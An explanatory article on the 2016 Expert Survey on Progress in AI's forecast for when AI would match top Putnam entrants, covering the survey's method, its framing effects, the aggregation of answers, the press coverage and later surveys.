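# The Putnam milestone in the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI

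## The survey and the wording of the Putnam question

In May and June 2016, a sample of machine learning researchers estimated a 50% chance that, by about 2050, AI would be able to match the best human entrants in the Putnam, a mathematics competition for university undergraduates. The date is based on a median of 33.8 years, from 45 people's answers to one question in a longer questionnaire on the future of AI.

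### The survey

Katja Grace and John Salvatier of AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI is likely to develop, ran the survey with Allan Dafoe, Baobao Zhang and Owain Evans. To get the views of people doing the research, they wrote to researchers with papers at two leading machine learning conferences of 2015, NIPS (now NeurIPS) and ICML. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports that they contacted 1,634 researchers and that 352 of them, or 21%, responded. The responses came in between May 3 and June 28, 2016. The paper appeared on the preprint server arXiv in May 2017 and in a journal in 2018.

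The survey's response rate was 21%, so its results may be biased if people with strong opinions about AI were keener to answer. The team tried to limit this bias by keeping the survey to about 12 minutes, promising confidentiality and leaving its subject out of the invitation. They also sent $250 to every tenth person who finished. Afterwards they looked up public profiles of the respondents and of 399 researchers who had not replied. The respondents had fewer citations and were somewhat more junior, averaging 8.6 years in the field compared with 11.1 for the others. Grace and colleagues considered these differences small. They also found that neither seniority nor citation count predicted when a person expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), their term for unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This finding gives some reassurance about bias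 in the HLMI forecasts, but it does not cover the Putnam forecasts.

It is harder to judge how much the respondents knew about the Putnam. They were experts in machine learning, and the closing questions covered their research area, their employer and how much thought they had given to advanced AI. No question covered whether they had ever taken part in a mathematics contest.

The Putnam item was in the fifth of the questionnaire's seven parts, a set of 32 narrow tasks called milestones. The others included folding laundry, winning the World Series of Poker and writing a bestseller. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) reports that each respondent saw four of the 32, chosen at random. With 352 respondents, that averages 44 per task, close to the 45 who answered the Putnam item. Those 45 gave three numbers for each of four mostly unrelated tasks, partway through a 12-minute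 survey, and were asked only for their "current best guesses", according to the welcome page in AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout*. Their answers are therefore quick impressions from informed people rather than worked-out forecasts.

### The competition

The Mathematical Association of America (MAA) organizes the William Lowell Putnam Mathematical Competition, which began in 1938. At the time of the survey, it was open to undergraduates at US and Canadian colleges who did not yet have a degree. No one may enter more than four times.

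Entrants sit the exam on a Saturday in December, in two three-hour sessions with six problems each. Under the MAA's *Putnam Instructions for Supervisors* (2025), they work alone with pen or pencil, without books, calculators, computers or rulers. They have to write out "all necessary steps of a proof", so a correct answer alone is not enough. Peter Shor, a former winner who helped prepare MIT's entrants for the 2015 contest, said in MIT News' *At Putnam, students rise to the challenge* that most problems need nothing beyond calculus, "but you need to be clever."

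Each problem is worth 10 points, for a maximum of 120, and graders give little partial credit. Gary Towsley, a contact for entrants at Geneseo, a college in New York State, warns them that partial credit requires "significant and substantial progress toward a solution." In the 2017 results, published in the MAA's *Announcement of Winners of the seventy-eighth competition*, none of the top 502 entrants received a 3, 4, 5 or 6 on any problem. Graders gave nearly full marks for a working proof and 2 points or fewer for almost everything else.

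Most entrants therefore score close to zero. According to counts in Ashland University's *2015 Putnam Mathematical Competition* (2016), 2,367 of the 4,275 students who took part in December 2015, the last contest before the survey, scored 0. That makes the median 0, although MIT News gave it as 1. The MAA reported a top score of 99 in 2015 and 114 in 2016. Louisiana State University put the 2016 median at 1. The top score in 2017 was 90.

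The MAA names the five highest-ranking individuals Putnam Fellows, or more if there is a tie. There were six in 2015, five in 2016 and six in 2017, when the title required 82 points. Fellows usually leave something unsolved. Nobody earned full marks on the last problem of the 2015 exam, and Joseph Gallian, in *The Putnam Competition from 1938-2012*, counted only four perfect scores in 73 contests. So in most years a machine could match the best humans without solving one or two of the problems.

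### What the item asked

The item read, "Perform as well as the best human entrants in the Putnam competition". A short explanation followed, describing the Putnam as a contest "whose questions have known solutions" but which the best young mathematicians find difficult. Respondents got no other description, apart from a definition of "feasible" that applied to all 32 tasks.

"The best human entrants" could mean the top scorer, the five or six Fellows, or a typical winning score. The choice can matter a good deal. In 2014, the winner scored 96 and three people tied for fourth place on 81, according to the MAA's *Statistics on the 2014 Competition*. Gallian found that between 1967 and 2012 the gap between first and fifth place ranged from one point to 35. The Fellows are probably the most natural reading, since "entrants" is plural.

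A fixed score would be a poor substitute for either, because the exam varies in difficulty. A score of 95 points would have won outright in 2017 but finished 19 points behind the leader in 2016. It makes more sense to compare a machine with the people who sat the same exam, but then one has to decide how many exams it must do well on. One good result might be luck. Requiring a Fellow's score every year would set a higher standard than almost any human has met. By Gallian's count, only eight people had been Fellows four times by 2012, the most the rules allow.

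The Putnam's problem setters already have a proof when they set a question, unlike in research, where a problem may have no solution that anyone can find. Respondents presumably took "known solutions" in this sense. The phrase does not mean that the machine may look the solutions up, but the item did not rule this out, and past solutions are easy to find. Kiran Kedlaya posts problems and solutions online in the *Putnam archive*, starting on the Monday night after each contest. A system trained on those pages could reproduce a proof it had already seen, so a test on an old exam is weaker evidence than a test on a new one.

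The AI Impacts questionnaire defines a task as "feasible" once at least one of the best resourced labs could get it working in less than a year if it chose to try. Respondents were to ignore whether any lab would make that choice. The forecast therefore concerns the date when a lab *could* do the task, which may be well before one does. If a lab starts work in January and has a system that matches the Fellows by November, the task was feasible by January at the latest, and it would have been just as feasible if no lab had tried. So a successful demonstration sets a latest possible date for the Putnam milestone, but the lack of one is only weak evidence that the milestone has not been reached.

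Several other conditions that shape the contest for humans have no counterpart in the item:

- **Time.** Human entrants get six hours. The item has no limit, so a system that needed a week per problem might count.
- **Computing budget.** The definition of "feasible" refers to the best resourced labs, which suggests a generous budget, but there is no figure. The definition of HLMI required machines to be "unaided" and cheaper than human workers. Neither condition appears in the Putnam item, so it is also unclear how much a person may help, for instance by choosing the best of many attempts.
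- **Grading.** A machine cannot enter officially, since only enrolled undergraduates can. Someone has to arrange the marking separately, and with marks bunched at the two ends of the scale, a lenient view of one gap in a proof could be worth eight points.
- **The form of the proof.** Students write in ordinary mathematical prose. A machine might instead write in a formal language such as Lean, in which a computer checks every step. That removes doubt about whether the proof is correct, but someone first has to translate the problem, which is a step that no student faces.

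A strict version of the milestone would require an AI to take a new exam in six hours, write its proofs in prose, and be marked to the usual Putnam standard. Relaxing any of these conditions makes the task easier, or at least no harder, so two respondents with the same view of AI progress could have given different dates because they had different tests in mind. The responses are unlikely to show which test each person pictured, because only a small random share of respondents saw the optional box for comments on how they had interpreted the tasks.

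The task questions also lacked the HLMI question's instruction to assume that scientific activity would continue "without major negative disruption." Someone who thought a war or an economic collapse might halt research could reasonably have allowed for it in a Putnam forecast, which would push the dates later.

The list also had an item on mathematical research, which required AI to prove theorems "routinely and autonomously", at a standard that top journals would publish, "including generating the theorems to prove." The people who set a Putnam problem know that it has a solution and expect a strong student to find it within a few hours. A researcher has no such assurances and must also judge which statements are worth proving. Shor made a similar distinction among people when he told MIT News that some great mathematicians had done badly on the Putnam and some people who did well had not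 gone on to great work, which he called "a question of speed versus depth."

Mostly different people answered the two mathematics items. Thirty-one respondents gave forecasts for mathematics research and 45 for the Putnam. Each respondent's four tasks were drawn at random from 32, so only about one person in eighty, or roughly four in the whole survey, would have seen both. Any difference between the two forecasts is therefore a difference between groups, since hardly any respondents compared the two tasks.

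### The two forms of the question

Some respondents answered the Putnam item by giving dates for fixed probabilities, and the rest gave probabilities for fixed dates. Everyone saw the same sentence about the Putnam, but the question at the top of the page and the three blanks under the item differed between the two groups.

| | Fixed-probabilities framing | Fixed-years framing |
|---|---|---|
| Question above the tasks | How many years until the task is feasible with a given chance? | How likely is the task to be feasible within a given time? |
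| Blanks under the Putnam item | Small chance (10%), even chance (50%), high chance (90%) | 10 years, 20 years, 50 years |
| What the respondent filled in | Three numbers of years | Three probabilities |

On both forms, respondents give three points on the same cumulative distribution, the curve showing the probability that the event has happened by each future date. Someone who thought the Putnam milestone had an even chance of arriving within 20 years would write "50%" in the middle blank of the fixed-years form and "20" in the middle blank of the other. People who received the fixed-years form tended to give later forecasts, although in principle the form should not matter.

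If the 45 respondents divided about evenly, each version of the Putnam question had only 22 or 23 answers. The appendix to the paper by Grace and colleagues lists 10, 25 and 50 years for the fixed-years group, but the questionnaire and the fuller results from AI Impacts list 10, 20 and 50. The questionnaire is more reliable on this point because it is a printout of the survey itself.

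## The median forecast, the spread of answers and the effect of framing

The respondents who filled in dates gave the Putnam milestone even odds within 35 years. Those who filled in probabilities gave it even odds within 50. AI Impacts published the median answer for each of the six blanks:

| Fixed-probabilities framing | Median answer | Fixed-years framing | Median answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance | 15 years | Within 10 years | 5% |
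| 50% chance | 35 years | Within 20 years | 20% |
| 90% chance | 55 years | Within 50 years | 50% |

Each figure is the median for one blank, so there may be no single respondent who wrote 15, 35 and 55.

The two groups nearly agree about the first 20 years but differ after that. A straight line between the first group's answers of 10% at 15 years and 50% at 35 years passes through 20% at 20 years, which is the second group's median answer. A similar line between the first group's later answers gives a probability of about 80% at 50 years, compared with 50% for the second group. The first group's forecast reaches 50% in 2051, and the second group's in 2066.

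### How general the framing effect was

AI Impacts reports that people also gave later forecasts on the fixed-years form for HLMI and for most of the tasks and occupations. People asked when there would be a 50% chance of HLMI gave a median of 40 years, but people asked for the chance of HLMI within 40 years gave a median of 30%. Grace and colleagues ran a regression on the HLMI answers, controlling for region, gender, seniority and citations, and found that people on the fixed-probabilities form gave dates about 30% sooner. The Putnam figure of 35 years is also 30% below 50, but with so few answers on each form, the match may be luck.

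The framing effect also appeared in later surveys. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that in 2023 the fixed-probabilities group gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 17 years, while the fixed-years group gave it the same chance within 34 years.

Patrick Levermore of Rethink Priorities, a research organization, disagrees that the effect was consistent across the narrow tasks. In *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”* (2023), he compared the two forms on ten tasks for which both gave a figure at ten years. By his count, the fixed-years form produced later forecasts for five tasks, the same forecast for three and earlier forecasts for two. One of the five appears to be misclassified. For transcribing speech, the fixed-probabilities group gave a 50% chance within 10 years and the fixed-years group gave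 65%, which is an earlier forecast. With that correction, the count is four later, three the same and three earlier.

Ten tasks is a small sample, and the published medians allow a comparison for all 32. The two forms of the question can be compared at the 50% level for 27 tasks, and the 90% level works better for the other five. In these comparisons, the fixed-years forecast is later for 23 tasks, the same for six and earlier for three. So Levermore is right that the effect was not universal, but it was common, and the Putnam item showed it.

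Grace and colleagues found "no clear guidance" in forecasting research on which of the two question forms gives more accurate predictions, so they averaged over both.

### From 45 answers to 33.8 years

Averaging the two forms takes some work, because one group gave dates and the other gave probabilities. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that analysts can combine such answers only by first turning each person's three points into a complete curve. Grace and colleagues did this in four steps:

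1. **Take three points per person.** Each respondent supplied three pairs of a date and a probability, whichever form they had.
2. **Fit a gamma curve to each person's points.** A gamma curve starts at 0% on the day of the survey and climbs smoothly towards 100%. It has two adjustable numbers: the shape, which determines how concentrated the probability is around the middle dates, and the scale, which stretches the curve over time. The fit is by least squares. For someone who answered 15, 35 and 55 years, it finds the curve F that makes (F(15) − 0.1)² + (F(35) − 0.5)² + (F(55) − 0.9)² as small as possible, where F(t) is the probability after t years.
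3. **Average the curves.** For each future date, take the mean of all the respondents' probabilities. The result is the aggregate forecast.
4. **Find where the average crosses 50%.** For the Putnam this happened at 33.8 years.

The published "median" is therefore the 50% point of an averaged curve. Readers can easily mistake it for the middle respondent's answer, and AI Impacts added a note to its results page explaining the difference.

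The paper's appendix lists 25 years instead of 20, but this is probably just an error in the text. If the team had used 25 to fit the fixed-years curves, those curves would be shifted slightly late.

### Why the published figure is earlier than both medians

The figure of 33.8 seems odd at first because it is lower than both 35 and 50, and an average of two groups should fall between them.

A simple calculation, which is an illustration and does not come from the paper, shows how much of this the method explains. Suppose everyone in each group had given exactly the group's median answers. A gamma curve with shape 5 and scale 7.2 years roughly matches the fixed-probabilities medians, and one with shape 1.5 and scale 42 years matches the fixed-years medians:

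| Curve | Raw medians | Values on the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Shape 5, scale 7.2 years | 10%, 50% and 90% at 15, 35 and 55 years | 6%, 53% and 88% |
| Shape 1.5, scale 42 years | 5%, 20% and 50% at 10, 20 and 50 years | 8%, 19% and 50% |

The first curve crosses 50% at 33.6 years and the second at 49.7. Their equal mixture, which is the average of the two probabilities at each date, crosses at 38.2 years. This is earlier than the halfway point of 41.7 because the first curve is much steeper around those dates and so affects the crossing point more. It is still more than four years later than the published figure. An uneven split between the forms would not remove this difference. If twice as many people had received the fixed-probabilities form as the other form, the mixture would cross at about 36 years.

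Differences among individuals can account for the rest. For example, three people might have gamma curves of shape 2 that reach even odds at 10, 35 and 100 years. By year 35, their probabilities are 98%, 50% and 12%. The average is 53%, so the aggregate reaches even odds sooner, at 31 years, than the middle person does at 35. The average at year 35 is above the middle person's 50% because the early forecaster has almost no probability left to assign after that year, while the late forecaster still assigns some before it.

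Adamczewski found a similar pattern when he reanalysed the 2023 survey. For HLMI, full automation of labor and four occupations, he compared the average of respondents' probabilities with the median at each date. The average was higher at early dates and lower at late ones. Using the median could therefore have produced a later Putnam date from the same answers. Adamczewski has very low confidence that either method is better.

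In 2016, the published figure for the other mathematics item, proving publishable theorems, was also earlier than either group's answers imply. It was 43.4 years, but the fixed-probabilities group put even odds at 50 years and the fixed-years group gave only a 40% chance by then.

The choice of a gamma curve probably matters less. The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it generally cannot pass through all three of a person's answers. Adamczewski found that the least-squares fit sometimes matched two answers and ignored the third, and he judged the fit extremely poor for more than 15% of the answers he examined. But when he switched to curves that matched all three points exactly, the aggregate forecast hardly changed. The Putnam question had only 45 answers, far fewer than the questions he worked with, so a few bad fits could have had more influence on its figure.

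### How far the answers varied

Grace and colleagues also give a 25–75% interval for the Putnam, but only as a chart bar without printed end points. As a rough substitute, the two-curve mixture above reaches 25% at about 25 years (2041) and 75% at about 60 years (2076). The real interval will differ because the real aggregate crosses 50% about four years earlier and includes differences among individuals that the mixture leaves out.

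An interval like this reflects both how unsure each respondent was and how much respondents disagreed with each other. A 25–75% interval of 2041 to 2076 could come from respondents who agreed completely, each giving a 25% chance by 2041 and a 75% chance by 2076. It could also come from respondents who were each certain of a date, with a quarter of those dates before 2041, a quarter after 2076 and the rest spread in between.

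The raw medians give some idea of how unsure individuals were about the Putnam. In the fixed-probabilities group, the median date for a 90% chance was 40 years after the median date for a 10% chance. Only publishable mathematics had a wider gap, at 80 years, while the gap for the World Series of Poker was four and a half years.

Measuring the disagreement would require the individual answers. Adamczewski released the data and code for the 2023 survey, but for the 2016 survey, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, which lists the organization's surveys and their materials, links only to the paper. The only sign of disagreement in the published Putnam numbers is the low aggregate, which is hard to explain if everyone in a group of respondents gave similar answers.

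Respondents may well have disagreed widely about the Putnam milestone. In Adamczewski's tables for 2023, the middle 70% of answers for a 50% chance of HLMI ranged from 7 to 50 years, among people who had all received the same form of the question. Those figures come from a later survey and concern a different event, so they do not indicate the spread for the Putnam, but they show how widely answers can vary around a single median.

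### What 45 answers can support

Sampling error differs from both kinds of spread. It is how much the result would have changed if the survey had drawn different people. Grace and colleagues estimated it for HLMI by bootstrapping, which meant redrawing the respondents at random 10,000 times, allowing repeats, and recording how the average curve moved. They published no such estimate for the Putnam milestone.

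If 22 people answered one form, a standard 95% confidence interval for its median runs from about the seventh answer to the sixteenth, ranked from lowest to highest. That range could easily span decades, so the 15-year difference between the two Putnam medians might be partly chance, even though its direction fits the general pattern. The data do support the looser conclusion that the typical respondent thought the milestone was decades away. Respondents to both forms gave it a probability of only about 20% within 20 years.

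The sample is also too small to compare subgroups. In the paper's best-known comparison, respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia gave HLMI even odds of arriving within 30 years, compared with 74 years for those from North America. Grace and colleagues made similar regional comparisons for four occupations and for full automation of labor, but not for the Putnam or any other narrow task. If the 45 people had the same mix as the whole survey, about 14 of them studied in Asia and 11 in North America, and each group was split again between two forms of the question. The HLMI result doesn't show that researchers who had studied in Asia expected the Putnam milestone sooner. But if region did matter as much for this question, the 33.8-year forecast would depend partly on who happened to be asked it.

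### Where the Putnam ranked among the 32 tasks

By the published medians, the Putnam was the second most distant of the 32 tasks:

| Task | Number of answers | Even odds |
|---|---|---|
| Proving publishable theorems | 31 | 43.4 years |
| Matching the best Putnam entrants | 45 | 33.8 years |
| Writing a *New York Times* bestseller | 27 | 33 years |
| Beating the best Go players after only as many training games as they have played | 42 | 17.6 years |

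Respondents placed the two mathematics items and the bestseller much later than the other 29 tasks, which all had medians below 18 years. Twenty of the 32 tasks had medians of ten years or less, including folding laundry (5.6 years) and writing a good high-school history essay (9.6 years).

The order within the top three is much less secure. The Putnam is forecast only 0.8 years after the bestseller, a gap too small to mean anything with 45 and 27 answers. It is forecast almost ten years before publishable mathematics, but that gap comes mostly from the later parts of the forecasts. On the fixed-years form, both mathematics items had medians of 5% within 10 years and 20% within 20, and differed only at 50 years, where the Putnam had 50% and research had 40%. On the other form, the median date for a 10% chance was 15 years for the Putnam, the latest of all 32 tasks, and 10 years for research.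 It is probably chance that the date for AI routinely proving publishable theorems came five years before the date for matching good undergraduates in a contest, since two small and almost entirely separate groups answered the two items.

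## How the forecast was reported in 2017 and 2018

Grace and colleagues did not draw attention to the Putnam forecast when they released their paper in May 2017. The abstract gives dates for six other milestones: translating languages (2024), writing high-school essays (2026), driving a truck (2027), working in retail (2031), writing a bestselling book (2049) and working as a surgeon (2053). The Putnam date is only a year from the bestseller date, so its distance does not explain the omission. Perhaps the Putnam was left out because, unlike a bestseller, it needs explaining. The abstract of the 2018 journal version, *Viewpoint*, names the same six milestones.

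The Putnam appears later in the paper, on a chart of 18 of the 32 tasks, which the team chose because a short label could describe them accurately. Each has a circle at its 50% date and a bar for its 25–75% interval. The caption describes all the milestones as matching or surpassing "human expert/professional performance", which is a loose description of a contest for undergraduates. A long table at the end of the paper gives the wording of the item, the number of people who answered it and the figure of 33.8 years.

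The paper explains the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities framings, which matter for reading the forecast, only in its supplement. It also uses the word "feasible" without defining it. AI Impacts gives the definition on its results page, but a journalist who read only the paper would not have known that the forecast was about what a leading lab *could* do, whether or not any lab tried.

### Grace's commentary

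Grace (2017) listed the eight findings she considered the most interesting in a June 8 blog post, *Some survey results!*, and did not include the Putnam forecast. She wrote that respondents expected AI to do many narrow tasks within a decade, and her example was writing pop songs.

In the same post, Grace warned readers that the chart combines answers to three separate sets of questions. The first was about HLMI, the second about four occupations and then the automation of all occupations, and the third about the 32 narrow tasks, including the Putnam. She knew that the first two sets had produced inconsistent answers. The aggregate forecast was 122 years for automating every occupation but 45 years for HLMI, even though machines that can do every task must already be able to do every job. She could not tell whether people had approached the narrow tasks more like the HLMI question or more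 like the occupation questions.

Even without that problem, a job should take longer to automate than a task with a similar name. The chart puts "math research" at 43 years and "AI researcher" at about twice that, which makes it look as if respondents thought AI research was much harder. Grace's answer was that "the '-er' is all-important", because one item is a task and the other a whole occupation. The Putnam date can reasonably be compared with the dates for publishable mathematics or the bestseller, which come from the same set of questions. But the chart also places it three years before "surgeon", which is an occupation, and that gap is very weak evidence that respondents thought surgery was harder than the Putnam.

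In his Slate Star Codex post about the survey, Scott Alexander compared the forecasts for AI research and for writing a bestseller. He asked why AI researchers had put their own work last, and suggested that they knew its difficulties in detail but had only a vague idea of what writing a bestseller involves. That may be true, but the bestseller was a narrow task and AI research was an occupation, and this difference could have produced much of the gap by itself.

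Grace discussed the Putnam forecast directly in a later post, on September 26. Grace (2017) reported that the median respondent thought either 16 or 28 of the 32 tasks were more likely than not within ten years, depending on the framing. (Strictly, the counts are of tasks with at least even odds. Nine of the 16 had a median of exactly 50%.) Only four tasks fell outside the ten-year period on both forms of the question:

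- translating a newly discovered language from a single document that also exists in English
- choosing and proving publishable theorems
- doing well in the Putnam
- writing a bestselling story

Saying that the respondents did not expect the Putnam milestone within a decade is safer than giving a single date. Readers can accept that statement without deciding which framing is better or whether a gamma curve was the right choice.

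Grace thought the large framing effects elsewhere in the survey suggested the guesses were "not super reliable", but she still expected them to be better than nothing and a good starting point for debate. Her post included a timeline of all 32 tasks, based on the framing that gave "slightly earlier results", though for the Putnam the two framings differed by 15 years. The timeline's figures differ from those in the paper, which combine both framings.

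### What the press covered

On a summary page for the survey paper, Grace and colleagues report that it ranked 16th in the 2017 list of most discussed articles from Altmetric, a company that tracks mentions of research online. AI Impacts' *Media discussion of 2016 ESPAI* lists 23 outlets that covered the survey but omits the Economist and Inverse, which also covered it.

AI Impacts found that most of the coverage summarized the results. Common themes were the gap between Asian and North American respondents, the economic effects of automation, and the 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome. Journalists usually described that chance as low, though Grace had thought a 5% chance of something like human extinction deserved special note. According to AI Impacts, Newsweek discussed universal basic income as a response to automation, the BBC described clothes-folding robots in detail, and Business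 Insider included a graph of the dates for a wide range of tasks. New Scientist noted the high chance of major social impact, and The Register mentioned how much the estimates varied. Slator, a site for the language industry, covered the forecasts about translation. The Putnam, a student mathematics contest, may have received less attention because so much of the interest was in jobs.

Many of the dates seem to have come from the abstract. Future Timeline's *Future milestones in AI predicted by experts* (2017) repeats all six of the abstract's milestones, and Becker's Hospital Review's *When will AI beat humans?* lists five of them. The World Economic Forum (2017) opened its article with truck drivers and surgeons.

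Some readers may have seen the Putnam only as a label on a chart. *Rise of the Machines* (2017), a blog post, reproduced figures from the paper next to the abstract. ScienceAlert and Big Think's *Here’s when machines will take your job, as predicted by A.I. gurus* also showed the results for many tasks at once, but neither discussed the Putnam. Robotics Law Journal's *Oxford AI Predictions* (2017), apparently a reprint of an MIT Technology Review article, didn't discuss it either. Of these pieces, only Lubin's article for the news site Inverse, *Experts Predict When A.I. Will Beat Humans In Everything*, discussed the Putnam.

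| Article or post | Putnam in the text? | What readers learned about uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Lubin | Yes, with the full description and 33.8 years | HLMI forecasts varied widely |
| ScienceAlert | No | The dates had a range from 25% to 75% |
| Slate Star Codex | No | Experts disagreed, and HLMI and all-occupations answers conflicted |
| Robotics Law Journal | No | Forecasts of about 40 years need caution; regions differed |
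| Big Think | No | Forecasts beyond 40 years may be unreliable; regions differed |
| Future Timeline | No | Regions differed |
| *Rise of the Machines* | No | Experts have a poor record with such predictions |

Seven pieces are a small part of the coverage, so they do not show that the press as a whole ignored the Putnam. None of the seven explained the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities framings or defined "feasible". Alexander discussed a different framing effect, the one between HLMI and the automation of all occupations, and concluded that the experts' statements contradicted "each other and quite often themselves". Only ScienceAlert explained the 25–75% range. It described a 25% chance that AI could drive trucks as "a slim chance" and a 75% chance as "fairly sure". Both phrases are rather strong for those probabilities.

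Some coverage of the Go item also changed its meaning by leaving out part of the wording. Robotics Law Journal, Big Think and ScienceAlert reported that the experts had expected AI to take about 12 years to beat the best human players. DeepMind's AlphaGo had already done so, and the three articles suggested that the forecasts might therefore be too cautious. But the survey asked about a system that trained on only as many games as a top human player. According to the item, AlphaGo had probably played a hundred million games against itself, compared with perhaps 50,000 in the career of the champion Lee Sedol, so its victories did not show whether the forecast was right. ZDNet did explain this difference, according to AI Impacts.

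### The Putnam in Inverse

Lubin's article copied the descriptions of 18 tasks from the paper's appendix, so readers saw the full description of the Putnam task instead of only the short label used on the chart. The tasks are listed in order of forecast date, and the Putnam is second from last, just before mathematics research.

Lubin's article describes the dates as the points where "the median response put a 50 percent chance" on a milestone. The figure comes from the averaged curve, not from a middle respondent's answer, though Lubin's reading is a natural one because the column is headed "median".

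Lubin also reports that 352 experts filled in surveys, but not that only 45 of them answered the Putnam item, a number given in the same table as the item's description. Lubin gives no range for the estimate either, so "33.8 years" looks much more precise than it was. A reader could easily have concluded that several hundred researchers had agreed on a date to within a few months.

The headline and introduction are about AI beating humans, but a system only had to tie with the best entrants to meet the Putnam milestone.

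### Doubts about forecasts of 40 years

Some critics thought the survey's dates were much too early. *Yet another misguided prediction about AI* (2017), a post on the blog of Utrecht University's Responsible Intelligent Systems project, responded to a New Scientist report of the HLMI forecast. The post treated it as obvious that computers of the present kind would never be capable of several things, including "understanding mathematics". This is not quite a prediction about the Putnam, because graders mark the written proof, and someone could believe that a machine understands nothing and still expect it to earn full marks.

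MIT Technology Review raised a more specific objection to the 45-year forecast for HLMI. According to the text in Robotics Law Journal, 40 years is about the length of a working life, so a change further away than that would come after everyone now working had retired. The article inferred that such a change could not come from any technology that today's experts have practical experience with, so their forecast deserved caution.

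The inference is weak because it relies on the forecast it is used to question. If HLMI is 45 years away, it may well depend on unfamiliar methods. But if the experts are wrong and HLMI is 15 years away, it might come from methods they already use. At most, the argument is a reason to be less confident in a distant date. It doesn't show whether that date is too early or too late.

ScienceAlert made the objection more psychological, saying that people tend to imagine the necessary advances will happen after their own time. AI Impacts interpreted Technology Review's argument similarly, as a theory that "40 years" stands for the end of the respondent's career. It replied in one sentence that it had found no evidence for this, and did not describe what it had checked.

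The published results support that reply, at least for HLMI. If people were placing HLMI just after their own retirement, senior researchers should have given earlier dates than junior ones. In the regression by Grace and colleagues, more senior researchers gave slightly later dates, by about 10% for each standard deviation of seniority, a difference well within what chance could produce. Robotics Law Journal also mentions that age made no difference to the predictions, a few paragraphs after the warning about 40 years. Region made a large difference. Researchers from North America gave dates 44 years later than those from Asia, a gap presumably too large to be explained by differences in the length of a working life.

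The median respondent had been working in the field for six years, which would leave 34 years of a 40-year career, almost exactly the published forecast for the Putnam. This is probably a coincidence, because respondents expected nearly all the other tasks much sooner, so they were not simply putting everything at the end of their careers.

Technology Review's version of the objection is also hard to apply to the Putnam, because the fixed-probabilities group's forecast falls within a 40-year working life but the fixed-years group's falls outside it.

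## Later surveys and what AI has done on the Putnam

Surveys in 2019, 2022 and 2023 asked about the Putnam again, and each group of researchers expected the milestone much sooner than the 2016 group had. AI systems reached it even earlier than those groups expected, by the end of 2025 on most interpretations of the milestone.

### The 2019 survey

*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of NeurIPS and ICML authors, conducted mostly in September and October 2019. The survey described the Putnam task in the same words as in 2016, but asked when it would be "achieved and made public" instead of when it would be feasible. This stricter condition should have pushed the forecasts later, because a lab has to do the task and announce it.

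The forecasts came out much earlier. On the fixed-probabilities form, 22 people answered the Putnam item:

| Chance of the milestone | Median answer in 2016 | Median answer in 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15 years | 5 years |
| 50% | 35 years | 12.5 years |
| 90% | 55 years | 20 years |

The 2019 median for even odds corresponds to early 2032, compared with 2051 for the same form in 2016.

Zhang and colleagues also combined both forms of the question and found that the date for even odds was 29.3 years earlier than in 2016. They measured this change against their own reanalysis of the 2016 answers, which took the median of the respondents' gamma parameters instead of averaging their curves, so it would be a mistake to subtract it from the published 2050 and get 2021. For the bestseller item, the new method moved the 2016 forecast from 2049 to 2059, so the Putnam's starting point was probably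 not 2050 either. The fixed-years form had also changed to ask about 1, 5 and 10 years, so for that group, any date more than 10 years away came from extending a fitted curve beyond the answers.

The 2019 results, unlike the published 2016 results, include the spread of individual answers. For a 50% chance, the middle half of the 22 answers ran from 8.5 to 50 years, and the full range was 4 to 400 years. With so few people and this much disagreement, a large difference between two medians could be partly luck. A test based on the overall distance between the two forecast curves showed a significant change for the Putnam and two other milestones, but a test based on the largest gap between the curves showed no significant change.

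The drop in the Putnam forecast comes from comparing two mostly different groups, so it is also unclear whether anyone changed their mind. The team recontacted the 2016 respondents, and 41 of them gave usable milestone forecasts, but fewer than ten people answered each milestone both times. Across all the milestones, the recontacted people on the fixed-probabilities form gave longer forecasts than before, though the stricter wording may explain that.

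### The 2022 and 2023 surveys

In the summer of 2022, AI Impacts returned to the original question, including its definition of "feasible". The *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) had 738 respondents, 17% of the researchers contacted. AI Impacts considers much of the 2019 data not directly comparable with its own because of the rewording, so the 2022 survey is the better comparison with 2016.

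The clearest Putnam figure from that survey is in Scott Alexander's essay *Through a Glass Darkly*, which lists dates from both surveys for each of the 32 tasks. For the Putnam, the dates are 2051 and 2027. The first is 2016 plus the fixed-probabilities median of 35 years, which is why it differs slightly from the published 2050. The second apparently comes from the same calculation, 2022 plus five years. Neither date reflects the fixed-years group's answers.

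The forecast fell from 35 years to 5, on the same form and with the same wording, which is far more than the six years between the surveys would explain. Alexander found that the forecast date for the median task had moved three years *later*, and suspected that respondents were partly choosing a number of years that sounded right for a task of that difficulty, whatever the current date. The Putnam was one of three large exceptions, along with publishable theorems and the bestseller. It seems to have sounded very hard to respondents in 2016 but only fairly hard to those in 2022.

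AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports 2,778 responses and about 250 estimates per task, more than five times the number behind the 2016 Putnam figure. Grace and colleagues name the six tasks, out of 39, that respondents expected to take more than ten years. The Putnam is not among them, so the aggregate forecast gave AI at least even odds of reaching that milestone by 2033. The team's charts show the 25–75% interval as a bar without printed end points.

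Grace and colleagues found that 15 of the 18 tasks on the 2016 paper's chart had later forecast dates in the new surveys than in 2016, and three had earlier ones. The published dates imply that these three were the Putnam, the bestseller and publishable theorems, which had the latest forecast dates in 2016.

There is no good evidence that the forecast date for the Putnam moved between 2022 and 2023. The only direct comparison covers the fixed-probabilities form of the question and uses averages that leave out the most extreme answers. It puts the 2023 forecast 2.9 years earlier, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 5 years later to 11 years earlier. The 2023 survey also included researchers from four additional publication venues, but this hardly affected the result, because their Putnam forecasts differed by about 0.05 years from those of researchers from the original two venues.

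### How the 2016 forecasts looked in 2023

By early 2023, two people had checked the 2016 forecasts against events, and both thought the respondents had done well. Neither counted the Putnam milestone as met.

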